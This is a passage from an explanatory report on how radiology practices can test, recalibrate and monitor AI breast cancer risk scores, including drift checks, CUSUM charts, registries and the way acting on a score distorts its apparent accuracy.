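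Sybil was also poorly calibrated. Its predictions were too spread out, underestimating the risk of low-risk nodules and overestimating that of high-risk ones. The underestimates are more worrying, because a doctor might cancel a follow-up scan after a low score. Half of the patients who turned out to have cancer had been given a one-year risk of 3.1% or less, compared with a median of 1.1% among the rest.

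Only the last of these results for Mirai and Sybil concerns calibration. The others describe how well the models rank people, which is easier to test. For Mirai, ranking is also nearly the only property that can be tested without extra work. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes Mirai's output as "non-normalized risk scores", so a score of 0.03 is not necessarily a 3% risk.

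The hospital in that study dealt with the problem by running Mirai on 114,229 of its own mammograms from 2006 to 2023, apparently the same archive described earlier. It wanted to offer some women faster access to further tests, so it chose the 10% of women with the highest one-year scores, about as many as its staff could handle. It estimated that about 60 in every 1,000 of these women would have cancer, around eight times the average in the archive. The hospital could then use Mirai sensibly even though it had no basis for quoting any woman a percentage risk.

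### When a practice is too small

A practice with 1,000 archived mammograms can still run a back-test, but with about 18 expected cancers it can detect only gross errors in the percentages, as calculated earlier. Its estimate of how well the score ranks patients would also be uncertain. An AUC of 0.70 would have an interval from about 0.58 to 0.82, too wide to tell whether the software meets even the FDA's goal of 0.64. Finding no gross failure would therefore not show that the score works on the practice's patients.

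The practice can learn more from questions that don't depend on cancers. Running the software on the archive shows how many examinations it rejects, how many women score above the 1.7% threshold, and whether average scores differ between scanners. If some examinations include a spare image of the same view, and the software allows one to be swapped for the other, the practice can repeat Clairity's substitution test on its own machines.

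To judge the score's accuracy, the practice has to rely on larger studies, which are useful only to the extent that their patients resemble its own. A clinic with a Selenia Dimensions whose patients are mostly White women over 50 can rely on Clairity's results with some confidence, at least for scores below 5%. One that serves mainly women under 50 should not quote the percentage as established fact, although it might still use the score to decide whom to invite for a fuller assessment. If several small practices pool their archives, they should also report each site's results separately, because opposite errors at two sites would cancel out in the pooled results.

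### When to recalibrate

If a back-test shows that a score ranks women well but gives the wrong percentages, the remedy may be recalibration, which converts each prediction into one that fits local outcomes:

recalibrated log odds = a + b × original log odds

When every risk is too high or too low by the same factor, b stays at 1 and only a changes. When the predictions are too spread out, as Sybil's were, a value of b below 1 brings them closer together. As long as b is positive, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same.

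Suppose a practice finds a ratio of 0.75 on every scanner and in every age group. It sets a to ln(0.75), or about −0.29, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.75. A woman whose original score was 2.2% now has a score of 1.66%, which is below the NCCN threshold. Recalibration can therefore change a patient's care, so the practice needs strong evidence before recalibrating.

The practice in the two-scanner table also had an overall ratio of 0.75, but recalibrating all its scores would be a mistake. The expected number of cancers would fall to about 95 on each machine. On scanner A, where the score had been accurate, the ratio would rise from 0.95 to 1.27, so the software would underestimate women's risk, while on scanner B it would still overestimate it. The practice should stop using the score on scanner B and find out why it fails there.

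The formula is also unsuitable for an error confined to one end of the scale. Allix5 was accurate in nine of ten groups and too high in the tenth, so lowering every score to correct the tenth would make the other nine too low. The FDA's warning about scores above 5% is a cruder remedy, but it does less damage.

Recalibration is justified when the practice has enough cancers to be confident of the error, the error is similar across machines and groups, and its cause is likely to last, such as a lower cancer rate in the region. If a practice had 14 cancers when 18 were expected, recalibrating could easily make accurate scores worse. The practice should also calculate a and b from one year's data and check them on data from different women in another year, since any formula will look good on the data that produced it. If the score comes from a commercial product, the practice should take the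 results to the manufacturer instead of quietly altering the numbers, because the FDA reviewed the percentages that the original software produces.

Some companies recalibrate their scores before selling them. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Files FDA 510(k) for AI Mammography-Based Risk Prediction Model* (2025) describes Lunit's score as "SEER-calibrated", a reference to the US government's programme of cancer registries. Matching the predictions to national rates should make them about right for the country as a whole. They could still be too high for a practice where breast cancer is a third less common than the national average, if its patients' images do not reflect the difference.

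## Monitoring a risk score while outcomes are still unknown

A back-test shows how a risk score performed on past patients, but the score can go wrong after a practice starts using it, and waiting five years to see which women develop cancer would reveal the fault too late. From the first day, the practice can monitor which images go into the software, which scores come out, and how much the scores change when the same women return. These checks can show within weeks that something has changed, though they cannot measure accuracy.

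### What to record from the first day

A practice can track six things without knowing any outcomes. The figures in this table are invented.

| What to record | Example of a warning | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | The software rejects 9% of examinations, up from 2% | Missing views, image type and routing |
| Software version | The version number changes without notice | The manufacturer's release notes |
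| Image source | A scanner receives new processing software | Whether the manufacturer supports it |
| Distribution of scores | The median score rises from 1.6% to 1.9% | When the rise began, and on which scanner |
| Share above the action threshold | 11% of women exceed it, up from 8% | Scanner, software version and the women's ages |
| Scores of returning patients | The average rises by 0.4 percentage points in a year, instead of the usual 0.1 | Scanner and software version at each visit |

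Failed runs matter partly because they change which women receive a score. If the software starts to reject mammograms from women with large breasts, whose examinations often need extra images, those women get no score, but the remaining scores may still look normal. The ACR practice parameter encourages manufacturers to report why their software rejected an examination, which makes such a pattern easier to find.

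Returning patients provide the best early evidence about a new scanner. Suppose 400 women come back after an upgrade, and their scores have risen by an average of 0.4 points since the previous year, when the usual rise is 0.1 points. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the average is 1.2 ÷ √400, or 0.06 points. The excess rise of 0.3 points is therefore five standard errors. A change in who attends cannot explain the excess, because the same women were scored both times.

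When the manufacturer updates the software, the practice can run both versions on the same stored examinations, as it would for organ volumes. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes such a comparison for a program that measures lung nodules. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients. Stored examinations come from the old scanner and cannot show the effect of a new one, so a practice needs both checks.

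### When 8% becomes 11%

Suppose 8% of women usually exceed the action threshold, and 11% of the next 1,000 do so after a scanner upgrade. The standard error is:

standard error = √(usual share × (1 − usual share) ÷ number of new patients) = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) = 0.86 percentage points

The rise of 3 points is therefore about 3.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise this large less than once in 1,000 such samples. This assumes the practice knows the usual share precisely. If the 8% came from only 1,000 earlier women, it would also be uncertain, and the rise would be about 2.3 standard errors.

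The practice now knows that something changed, but not whether the scores are wrong. The upgrade may have inflated them. A nearby clinic may have closed and sent over its patients with a family history of breast cancer, in which case the higher scores may be right. The old scores may also have been too low, and the new images corrected them. Separating the results by scanner and age, and looking at returning patients, will narrow the possibilities.

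Equipment changes can have much larger effects. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a routine software upgrade to a mammography system that tripled the share of examinations an AI program flagged for recall, to nearly half. The program worked acceptably again after the team set a new threshold for the upgraded system. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that a program flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each type of machine had its own threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography program, which ran on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites without influencing care, also needed its threshold recalibrated because of a distribution shift.

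Those programs detect cancer, and a site can adjust their thresholds to suit its images. The 1.7% threshold for five-year risk, however, comes from a guideline, and a practice that raised it to bring the share of high-risk women back to 8% would no longer be following that guideline. If the share rose because the scanner inflated the scores, the practice needs corrected scores. If it rose because more high-risk women now attend, the scores need no correction, and raising the threshold would deny some women extra care.

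An unchanged distribution doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. If a routing fault gave each woman the score of the next woman on the list, the median and the share above the threshold would stay the same, although almost every woman would have the wrong result. Comparing returning patients' new scores with their old ones would expose this fault, because the two would bear little relation to each other. But no stability check would expose an error that had been the same since the program's first day.

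Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A practice that checks five measures every month makes 60 comparisons a year. With limits at two standard errors, about three would raise an alarm by chance. With limits at three standard errors, a false alarm would occur about once in six years, but a small practice would miss more real changes. In a practice that scores 100 women a month, the share above the threshold would have to rise from 8% to more than 16% to raise an alarm in a single month.

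### Why Assess-AI suits haemorrhages better than risk scores

The American College of Radiology (2024) launched its Assess-AI registry in November 2024 and later published the technical framework in its own journal. According to its *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating sites submit examination details, the AI's result, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. Sites first remove identifying information, except the examination date.

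The registry's language model then answers a set question about each report, such as "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?", with positive or negative. The ACR calls this answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry compares it with the AI's result to calculate concordance, which is how often the two agree. A site can see its concordance over time beside that of other sites, and can open individual disagreements on its own computers to find out which result was right (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026, *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*).

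This design is sensible for checking haemorrhage detection. Suppose someone applied it to a five-year risk score in 1,000 women with clear mammograms, 110 of whom score above the action threshold. Radiologists would have reported no cancer in all 1,000. If the registry counted a high score as a positive result, it would record 110 disagreements and a concordance of 89%. A program that gave every woman a risk of 0% would achieve 100%. A program would therefore have lower concordance if it identified women at high risk, even if it identified them correctly.

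The registry also has no outcomes to use instead. None of the four kinds of data shows whether a woman later developed cancer, and de-identified records are hard to match with a cancer registry. However, each site can re-identify its own cases. If the registry added a field for cancer outcomes, sites could look them up locally and send only the result.

Assess-AI could be more useful for helping to explain why risk scores shift. It already tracks scanners, protocols and software versions, and compares sites that use the same product. If average risk scores rose at every site on the day of an update, the software would be the likely cause, while a rise at only one site would probably have a local explanation. The registry would need many participants for this. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an early report in Radiology Business, counted four health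 systems fully live, with dozens more joining.

### A trial of monitoring without a reference standard

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that needs no reference standard. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summaries. To simulate clinical use, the researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on 898 old X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, are affiliated with Newton's Tree, whose platform they were testing.

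FAMOS monitored the images, the programs' results and the readers' agreement with those results. To monitor the images, the researchers used a neural network to convert each X-ray into a long list of numbers, which they condensed to 27. They then calculated how far each X-ray lay from the average, allowing for how those numbers normally vary together. At the first trust, 78 of the 898 X-rays exceeded the distance limit, and Luis and colleagues attributed 90% of these to genuine problems such as poor positioning, implants and artefacts.

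The number of unusual images is less informative than it looks because the researchers derived the limit from the same X-rays, in a way that would put slightly fewer than one in ten above it whatever their quality. To detect change, a practice could derive the limit the same way from one year's images and count how many of the next year's images exceed it.

To monitor the results, FAMOS used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of evidence that the rate of positive results has changed. One chart looked for a doubling of the odds of a positive result and another for a halving. The probability p that each patient would have a positive result came from age and sex. For a doubling, the points are:

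positive result: + ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))

negative result: − ln(1 + p)

With an expected rate of 8%, each positive result adds 0.62 to the running total and each negative result subtracts 0.08 from it. While the rate stays at 8%, the total tends to fall. If the odds double, the total rises by an average of about 0.03 per patient until it crosses a limit. The researchers set this limit by simulation so that a stable program would cross it about 5% of the time.

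A CUSUM chart is better than monthly percentages at detecting a small, lasting change, provided it is designed to detect one that small. If the rate rose from 8% to 11%, as in the scanner example, the total on this chart would have almost no tendency to rise or fall, and the alarm might not sound for a very long time. The total on a chart designed for a 1.5-fold increase in the odds would rise by about 5 points per 1,000 patients.

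The charts gave three signals for the first program and one for the second, while most findings remained stable. Chance would produce about four signals in 80 charts, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts. Nobody checked whether the programs had become less accurate, so the signals may have been false alarms. The platform's monitoring can show whether a program behaves consistently, but the paper also calls it performance surveillance, which is a broader claim than the study tested.

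In the third part, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust, where experienced reporting radiographers had dedicated time for the task. At the second, where senior trainee radiologists did it around clinical work, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to 83%. No individual reader's chart crossed its limit. The trainees may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the AI was reliable. The study had no reference standard to distinguish these explanations.

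A practice could apply the first two parts of FAMOS to a risk score with little change. The third part would be much less useful, for the same reason that concordance is less useful.

### What radiologists do at present

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still being evaluated. The most common method was to compare past AI results with radiology reports by hand, and most of their experience with it came from testing before full use. Only one radiologist described software that extracted findings from reports automatically.

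The main obstacle was time. One interviewee did the work unpaid. Another said the vendor had suggested no way to monitor its product. Several were sceptical of asking radiologists to record whether they agreed with each result. One called this "alert reporting because it depends on the user clicking a button", and said people tend to click on the errors and ignore the normal cases.

The study is small. It selected radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring was probably rarer among radiologists in general. Practice may have improved since the interviews, which took place before Assess-AI began. But the programs these radiologists used mostly detected or measured something on the image, and if monitoring was rare for findings that appear in a report, it was unlikely to be common for risks that don't appear there. Four of the radiologists thought that methods without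 a reference standard could supplement the usual comparison with one.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some statistical methods not only detect change but also try to estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. They have to make an assumption in place of the missing outcomes, because images and scores alone are not enough to determine accuracy. Women in two towns could have identical mammograms and scores but different cancer rates, perhaps because a harmful gene variant is more common in one town.

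One approach estimates performance from the software's own probabilities. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 women with predicted risks of 1%, 2% or 5%, calculating the AUC from expected instead of observed cancers gives 0.65, which is moderately close to the actual 0.71. The method cannot test calibration because it assumes that the predictions are right, so its estimate of the observed-to-expected ratio is always 1. If a faulty update doubled every risk, the estimated AUC would rise slightly to 0.66 and the estimated ratio would still be 1, although the true ratio would be 0.54.

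A second approach takes cancer rates from a back-test and applies them to new patients. In the same example, the observed risks in the three groups were 0.8%, 2.2% and 7.1%. If 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 of the next 10,000 women fall into these groups, the practice would expect 40 + 66 + 142 = 248 cancers. This estimate is reasonable if more high-risk women have started to attend. But if a new scanner has inflated the scores of the same kind of women as before, the true number would still be about 185, and the estimate would be a third too high. The method works only if a given score carries the same risk as it did in the back-test, which may not be true after a scanner change.

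Other methods compare models or adjust the scores. Chow and colleagues mention a proposal by Venugopal and colleagues to run two similar models beside the one in use and look for disagreement. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but all three models may make the same mistake. Chow and colleagues also cite Roschewitz and colleagues, who tracked changes in the distribution of an AI's predictions on mammograms and recalibrated them automatically. That method adjusts the scores from a new machine until their distribution matches that of the old machine's scores, so it assumes that the women imaged on the two machines are similar. In a practice that had just taken over a high-risk clinic, it would remove a real difference in risk.

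Researchers can test methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes only on cases where the outcomes are already known. Success with software that detects cancer on a mammogram does not show that a method also works for a five-year forecast. A practice can run a more relevant test on its own archive by estimating the accuracy before looking at the outcomes. In the invented back-test of two scanners, the software predicted 126 cancers on each machine, but 120 occurred on scanner A and only 69 on scanner B. A method based on the software's own probabilities would have estimated a ratio of 1 between predicted and actual cancers on both machines, and so missed the failure on B. Simply tracking the average score would have done better, because the difference between 2.1% on A and 2.8% on B was a good reason to investigate scanner B and its patients.

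A practice can use these estimates to decide where to look first, but they do not justify telling a patient that her 3% risk score is accurate.

### Following patients until the outcomes arrive

To check the score once outcomes are known, the practice has to store each result with the patient's identity, the date of the examination, the scanner and the software version. It should keep the exact score, because a category such as "high risk" cannot be turned back into a percentage. For a five-year risk score, it has to keep these records well beyond five years. Luis and colleagues lost the image and result data from their second trust because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them.

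Once a year, the practice matches its list with a cancer registry and health records. It should leave out the most recent months until their diagnoses have reached the registry, since missing diagnoses would make the score appear to overestimate risk.

The practice can start comparing observed with expected cancers before the five years are over, but it needs to know how many should have appeared by each date. It can take the timing from a back-test:

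expected by a given date = sum of each woman's five-year risk × share of five-year cancers that normally appear by then

In an invented example, 10,000 women receive scores at the start of 2026 with an average five-year risk of 2%, so the software predicts 200 cancers. In the back-test, 12% of the five-year cancers had appeared after one year, 30% after two and 55% after three. Suppose the true risk is 30% higher than the software predicts.

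| Time since the score | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | Observed ÷ expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 24 | 31 | 1.29 (0.91 to 1.84) |
| Two years | 60 | 78 | 1.30 (1.04 to 1.62) |
| Three years | 110 | 143 | 1.30 (1.10 to 1.53) |
| Five years | 200 | 260 | 1.30 (1.15 to 1.47) |

The practice would have reasonable evidence of an error after two years instead of five. However, some cancers diagnosed in those two years may already have been present at the time of the scan, so the early results reflect how well the score detects existing cancer more than how well it predicts future cancer. A score could look accurate for two years and still predict later cancers poorly.

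Checking the interval every year gives chance several opportunities to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart can allow for this. To look for a ratio R above 1, the practice updates a running total each month and never lets it fall below zero:

new total = old total + observed cancers × ln(R) − expected cancers × (R − 1)

With R set to 1.3 and steady accumulation, the total in this example reaches about 2.5 after two years and 4.5 after three. With a limit of 4, the chart would signal late in the third year. The practice should choose the limit by simulating a well-calibrated score many times and checking how often the chart gives a false alarm. The practice also needs a second chart, with R below 1, to detect overestimates.

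If the manufacturer releases a new version every year, the cancers that appear in 2030 can only be used to evaluate versions that the practice no longer uses. The practice can solve this by keeping the original images, in the form the software needs, and running the current version on them each year. This back-tests the current version on the women scored in 2026, with more outcomes known every year. However, any care that women received because of their original scores may have affected those outcomes.

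### Screening programmes and mobile patients

This kind of follow-up is easier in a national screening programme. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres. The researchers chose examinations from 2016 to get three years of follow-up before covid-19 disrupted screening. The retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services with 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening for most women. Both studies tested programs that detect cancer. A five-year risk score would need nearly two more years of follow-up, but researchers could use the same records.

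An independent US practice has no equivalent. If 8% of its patients left each year, only 66% would remain after five years. Matching with a state cancer registry helps a great deal, because the registry also records cancers in women who have moved to another hospital in the same state. If the practice can match women whose names or addresses have changed, it loses track only of those who leave the state. For those women, it should count expected cancers only up to the date they moved. In the example above, a woman with a 2% five-year risk who moved after two years would add 0.006 cancers to the expected total instead of 0.02, because 30% of the five-year cancers normally appear by then.

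A large integrated health system such as Kaiser Permanente is closer to a national programme and could monitor a risk score properly on its own. Most other US practices would need to combine their results through a registry or a group of practices. The manufacturer is best placed to organise this because it has customers in many places.

### Who is responsible

The manufacturer has the clearest legal duty. The FDA's order for software that predicts breast cancer from images requires a plan for monitoring the software after sale. US rules also require manufacturers, hospitals and outpatient imaging facilities to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must report certain malfunctions as well. These reports depend on someone suspecting the device. If software gives a woman a risk of 1% instead of 3% and she develops cancer three years later, her doctors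 will have no obvious reason to file a report. A practice should therefore ask for the manufacturer's monitoring plan before buying the product, and check whether it covers cancer outcomes or only complaints and failed runs.

The ACR practice parameter assigns most of the local work to an AI governance group, which should include at least one physician qualified to use the software. The group oversees selection, testing, monitoring and retirement. The practice keeps an inventory of each model's version, deployment date, test results and monitoring data. It should also set up a way to monitor the software, use performance reports, and review complications that may be related to AI. Manufacturers should tell customers before deploying a new version.

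These are sensible duties, but the parameter doesn't specify how often to perform them, what to measure or what limits to apply. A practice could satisfy the monitoring section with a monthly report of how often a risk program ran successfully. According to an ACR announcement, the parameter and the college's recognition programme for AI guide sites to "define stop rules". The copy of the parameter on the ACR's server mentions "sunsetting" a model but contains no stop rules, so each practice has to write its own.

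The UK divides the work similarly, with manufacturers legally responsible for surveillance after sale and departments for local monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists is more specific than the ACR in some respects. It advises each department to name the person responsible for monitoring, and provides questions for suppliers, including a request for their surveillance plan. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to list the current version of any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation.

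A registry such as Assess-AI supplies figures and comparisons, but the practice has to decide what to do about them. Most of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed thought that vendors and healthcare providers should share responsibility, and one objected to leaving vendors "to mark their own homework". A vendor cannot check a risk score alone, because the practice or a cancer registry holds the outcomes.

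### When to suspend a score

In its letter to the FDA, the ACR listed events that should lead to further assessment: a breached performance limit, long delays, missing output, new hardware or software, a changed imaging protocol, and a change in the patient population. It said a site may return to an earlier version or suspend access when patient safety is at risk, and should evaluate the software again before restoring full use. Coombs and colleagues recommend monthly reviews with thresholds that trigger an investigation. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, prompting a targeted review.

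A risk score needs different triggers. A practice could adopt rules like these before it starts:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A score reaches the wrong patient's record, or comes from an unsupported machine | Stop the affected scores at once |
| The software version changes without notice | Withhold scores until the practice has rerun its stored examinations |
| The share above the threshold moves by more than three standard errors | Investigate, but continue |
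| The share moves and returning patients' scores shift as well | Suspend the score on the affected scanner |
| The observed-to-expected ratio is outside 0.80 to 1.25 and its interval excludes 1 | Stop quoting percentages and contact the manufacturer |

The last rule can apply while the interval still includes acceptable values. In the example above, it would apply after two years, when the ratio was 1.30 and the interval was 1.04 to 1.62. A practice that waited until the whole interval was above 1.25 would still be quoting the percentages after five years, when the interval was 1.15 to 1.47.

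A practice can suspend a five-year risk score sooner than it would suspend software that finds strokes, because a few weeks' delay does little harm and the practice can score the stored images later. During the suspension, radiologists still read the mammograms, and doctors can still assess risk from age and family history. A suspension lasting months does more harm, because some women at high risk would miss an MRI scan that the score would have prompted.

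The practice also has to deal with the scores it has already issued. In the scanner example, 110 of 1,000 women exceeded the threshold, when the practice expected about 80. If the upgrade inflated the scores, about 30 women may have been offered extra care because of the fault, but nobody can tell from the total which women they are. The practice would have to find every woman scored since the upgrade, obtain a corrected score for each, and contact those whose recommended care had changed.

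## When acting on a risk score changes the outcome

A practice can follow its patients for five years and still misjudge a risk score if doctors acted on it. A high score may lead a woman to take a preventive drug, which lowers her chance of cancer, or to have an extra MRI scan, which may find a cancer years before a mammogram would. The number of cancers the practice counts then depends partly on the care that followed the score.

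### How a correct score comes to look wrong

Suppose software correctly gives 1,000 women a five-year breast cancer risk of 8%, so the practice expects 80 cancers under usual care. These figures and those that follow are invented. If half of the women take a drug that cuts the incidence by 40%, they have 24 cancers and the other half have 40, a total of 64. If the women have an extra MRI scan instead, the scans might find 12 cancers that would otherwise have been found after year five, raising the five-year count to 92.

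| Care after the score | Cancers counted | Observed ÷ expected | How the score looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 80 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Half take the drug | 64 | 0.80 | Too high |
| Extra MRI | 92 | 1.15 | Too low |
| Both, with 12 diagnoses still brought forward | 76 | 0.95 | About right |

The last row would reassure the practice only because the drug and the scans changed the number of cancers in opposite directions. Treatment can also hide a real fault in the score. If the women's true risk were 10%, they would have 100 cancers under usual care and 80 if half of them took the drug. The ratio would then be 1.00 even though the score understated the risk by a fifth.

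Including more patients doesn't help. With 1,000 women, the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.80 runs from 0.63 to 1.01, so the practice might attribute the shortfall to chance. With 10,000 women, the interval would run from 0.74 to 0.86, and the practice would be confident in the wrong conclusion.

If a scan finds a cancer in the first year instead of the third, the two-year total rises but the five-year total stays the same. A practice that compares observed with expected cancers every year could therefore see an early excess that later shrinks. Some of the 12 additional cancers might also never have caused symptoms, and the practice cannot tell from the count which ones.

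### More cancer where doctors look harder

Doctors usually reserve the extra MRI for women with high scores, which can make a worthless score seem to predict cancer. Suppose a program picks 1,000 of 10,000 women at random and labels them high-risk. With mammography alone, every group of 1,000 would have 20 cancers diagnosed in five years. The 1,000 labelled women also have MRI scans, which detect 12 more. The practice then records 32 cancers per 1,000 women with high scores and 20 per 1,000 among the rest, so the labelled women seem to have 1.6 times the risk of the others.

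To detect this, the practice would also have to scan a random sample of low-scoring women. If MRI found cancer as often in them as in high-scoring women, the score would not help choose whom to scan. Malignancy scores for lung nodules have the same problem when doctors biopsy only high-scoring nodules, because cancers among the others go unrecorded until they grow.

### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

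A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it prevents the predicted event, and self-fulfilling if acting on it helps cause the event. A self-fulfilling prediction can hide harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It treats only the patients for whom a model's predicted survival is longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited.

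In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months when everyone has radiotherapy. Under the new policy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 30 in the fast-growing group do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

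Conversely, a score's AUC can fall because acting on the score helped patients. In the earlier invented table of 10,000 women, the 1,000 with a score of 5% had 71 cancers, and the AUC was 0.71. If all 1,000 had taken a drug that prevented 40% of those cancers, about 28 fewer women would have had cancer and the AUC would have been 0.67. A practice that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the score even though it had helped prevent cancers.

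Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means benefit and when it means harm. If nobody had the treatment before and doctors now give it to high-risk patients to prevent a bad outcome, a fall in AUC indicates benefit. This rule is unreliable for a breast practice because it assumes that there are only two kinds of patient and that nothing else changed, whereas a new scanner can also lower the AUC. The rule also fails for MRI. If scans added 12 diagnoses to the 71, the AUC would rise to 0.73 and the scans would count as harmful under the rule, even if earlier treatment saved lives.

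Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example, because a model built on past patients would predict 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for their simplified setting, that if a model stays well calibrated after doctors start using it, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either treatment did not change, or the change did not affect the outcome. A useful score for preventive treatment should therefore begin to look miscalibrated. But the proof concerns care that changes the predicted event. An MRI scan that finds a cancer two years sooner may help the woman a great deal, but she is still recorded as having cancer within five years.

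Recalibrating a score that doctors act on can start a cycle. In the example of 1,000 women, suppose doctors offer the drug at a predicted risk of 7% or more. After counting 64 cancers, the practice lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 6.4%. Nobody in the next group then qualifies for the drug, so 80 cancers occur where the score predicts 64, and the practice raises the predicted risk back to 8%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite studies of such repeated updates by two groups, one led by Perdomo and the other by Liley.

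Acting on a risk score also makes the score harder to monitor. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of TREWS, a hospital program that estimates a patient's probability of septic shock under standard care alone. Once doctors give extra treatment to the patients it flags, nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients under standard care alone, but ordinary monitoring methods assume that this outcome can be observed. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the quantity to monitor must be defined causally, and that this definition determines whether routine records are enough or an experiment is needed.

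A practice that uses a breast cancer risk score has to decide whether a score of 8% means the risk under usual care or the risk after whatever care the score prompts. A woman deciding whether to take a preventive drug needs to know her risk without the drug.

### Separating the score from the care it prompts

A back-test avoids the problem because no doctor saw the scores at the time, and it raises few ethical difficulties beyond the use of old records. But it measures risk under the care given then, when some women already took preventive drugs or had MRI scans because of their family history. If such care has since become more common, the result no longer describes risk under usual care. A back-test also cannot show whether acting on the score helps anyone.

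A practice can instead run the software on current patients and hide the scores from everyone, which tests it on the present scanners and patients. This becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. In the example, hiding the scores for five years would allow 16 cancers that the drug could have prevented. That might be acceptable while nobody knows whether acting on the score helps, but it is hard to defend once a guideline recommends extra care above a threshold, as the NCCN's now does. Revealing only the highest scores would reduce the harm, but it would remove the women whose scores matter most from the test. Hiding the scores for only a few months is easier to justify, but it can reveal only technical faults, not whether the percentages are right.

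If the practice offers the drug to 500 randomly chosen women with a score of 8% and usual care to the other 500, it can test the score in the usual-care group and measure the drug's effect by comparing the two groups. With full uptake, it would expect 40 cancers in the usual-care group and 24 in the drug group, a difference of only about two standard errors. The test of calibration would also be imprecise. Even for a perfectly calibrated score, the confidence interval around the ratio of observed to expected cancers would run from 0.74 to 1.35.

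This design assumes that women in the usual-care group do not get the drug elsewhere. The practice must also compare women by the group it assigned them to, whether or not they accepted the offer, since those who accept may differ from those who refuse. Random allocation is ethical when doctors are unsure whether the care helps. It is also easier to defend when there are too few MRI appointments for everyone, because some women will go without anyway.

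Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise care-givers, giving only some of them access to the model. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups measures the effect of providing the score, even when care-givers ignore or misunderstand it. Such a trial needs many care-givers, because patients of the same care-giver tend to receive similar care. Comparing outcomes before and after a practice adopts the score is cheaper, but other changes over the same period could explain the difference.

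If doctors have already acted on the scores, the practice can try to adjust for treatment. One method adds back the cancers that the drug prevented:

cancers expected without the drug = cancers among women who took it ÷ (1 − reduction in risk)

In the example, this gives 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40, and adding the 40 cancers among the other women restores the total of 80. The result is accurate only if the assumed effect is accurate. If many women stopped taking the drug and it prevented only 20% of their cancers, they would have 32 cancers. Dividing 32 by 0.6 would give 53, for a total of 93, and the practice would wrongly conclude that the score was about 14% too low.

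The other method counts only untreated women. It assumes that, at a given score, treated and untreated women had the same risk before treatment. Suppose women with a family history have a true risk of 10% and take the drug, while the rest have a true risk of 6% and decline. The untreated 500 would have 30 cancers instead of the expected 40, and the score would look too high, even though 8% was the correct average for the whole group. Statisticians can give extra weight to untreated women who resemble the treated ones, but they can judge resemblance only by characteristics in the records. Adjustment is the easiest approach to justify ethically because it denies nobody care, but it provides the weakest evidence.

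Developers could reduce the need for adjustment by building models that predict the outcome under each option, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. The woman in the example would learn that her risk is 8% without the drug and 4.8% with it. Checking both figures would still require a trial or strong assumptions about who takes the drug.

### The ScreenTrustMRI trial

A risk score is accurate if its percentages match how often the outcome occurs under a stated kind of care, and useful if patients do better when their doctors have it. An accurate risk of 8% is of little use if no available care improves the outcome. A Swedish trial suggests that a score can also be useful without being a percentage.

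The ScreenTrustMRI trial tested AISmartDensity, a research program that analyses mammograms. Several of the trial's researchers also developed the program. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. The first estimates the risk of a cancer diagnosis within five years, the second estimates how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of a cancer that is already there. The program combines the three results and adjusts for age to produce a score, which is not a probability. The researchers set the cut-off at 1.97 because about 8% of women in earlier data had scored higher.

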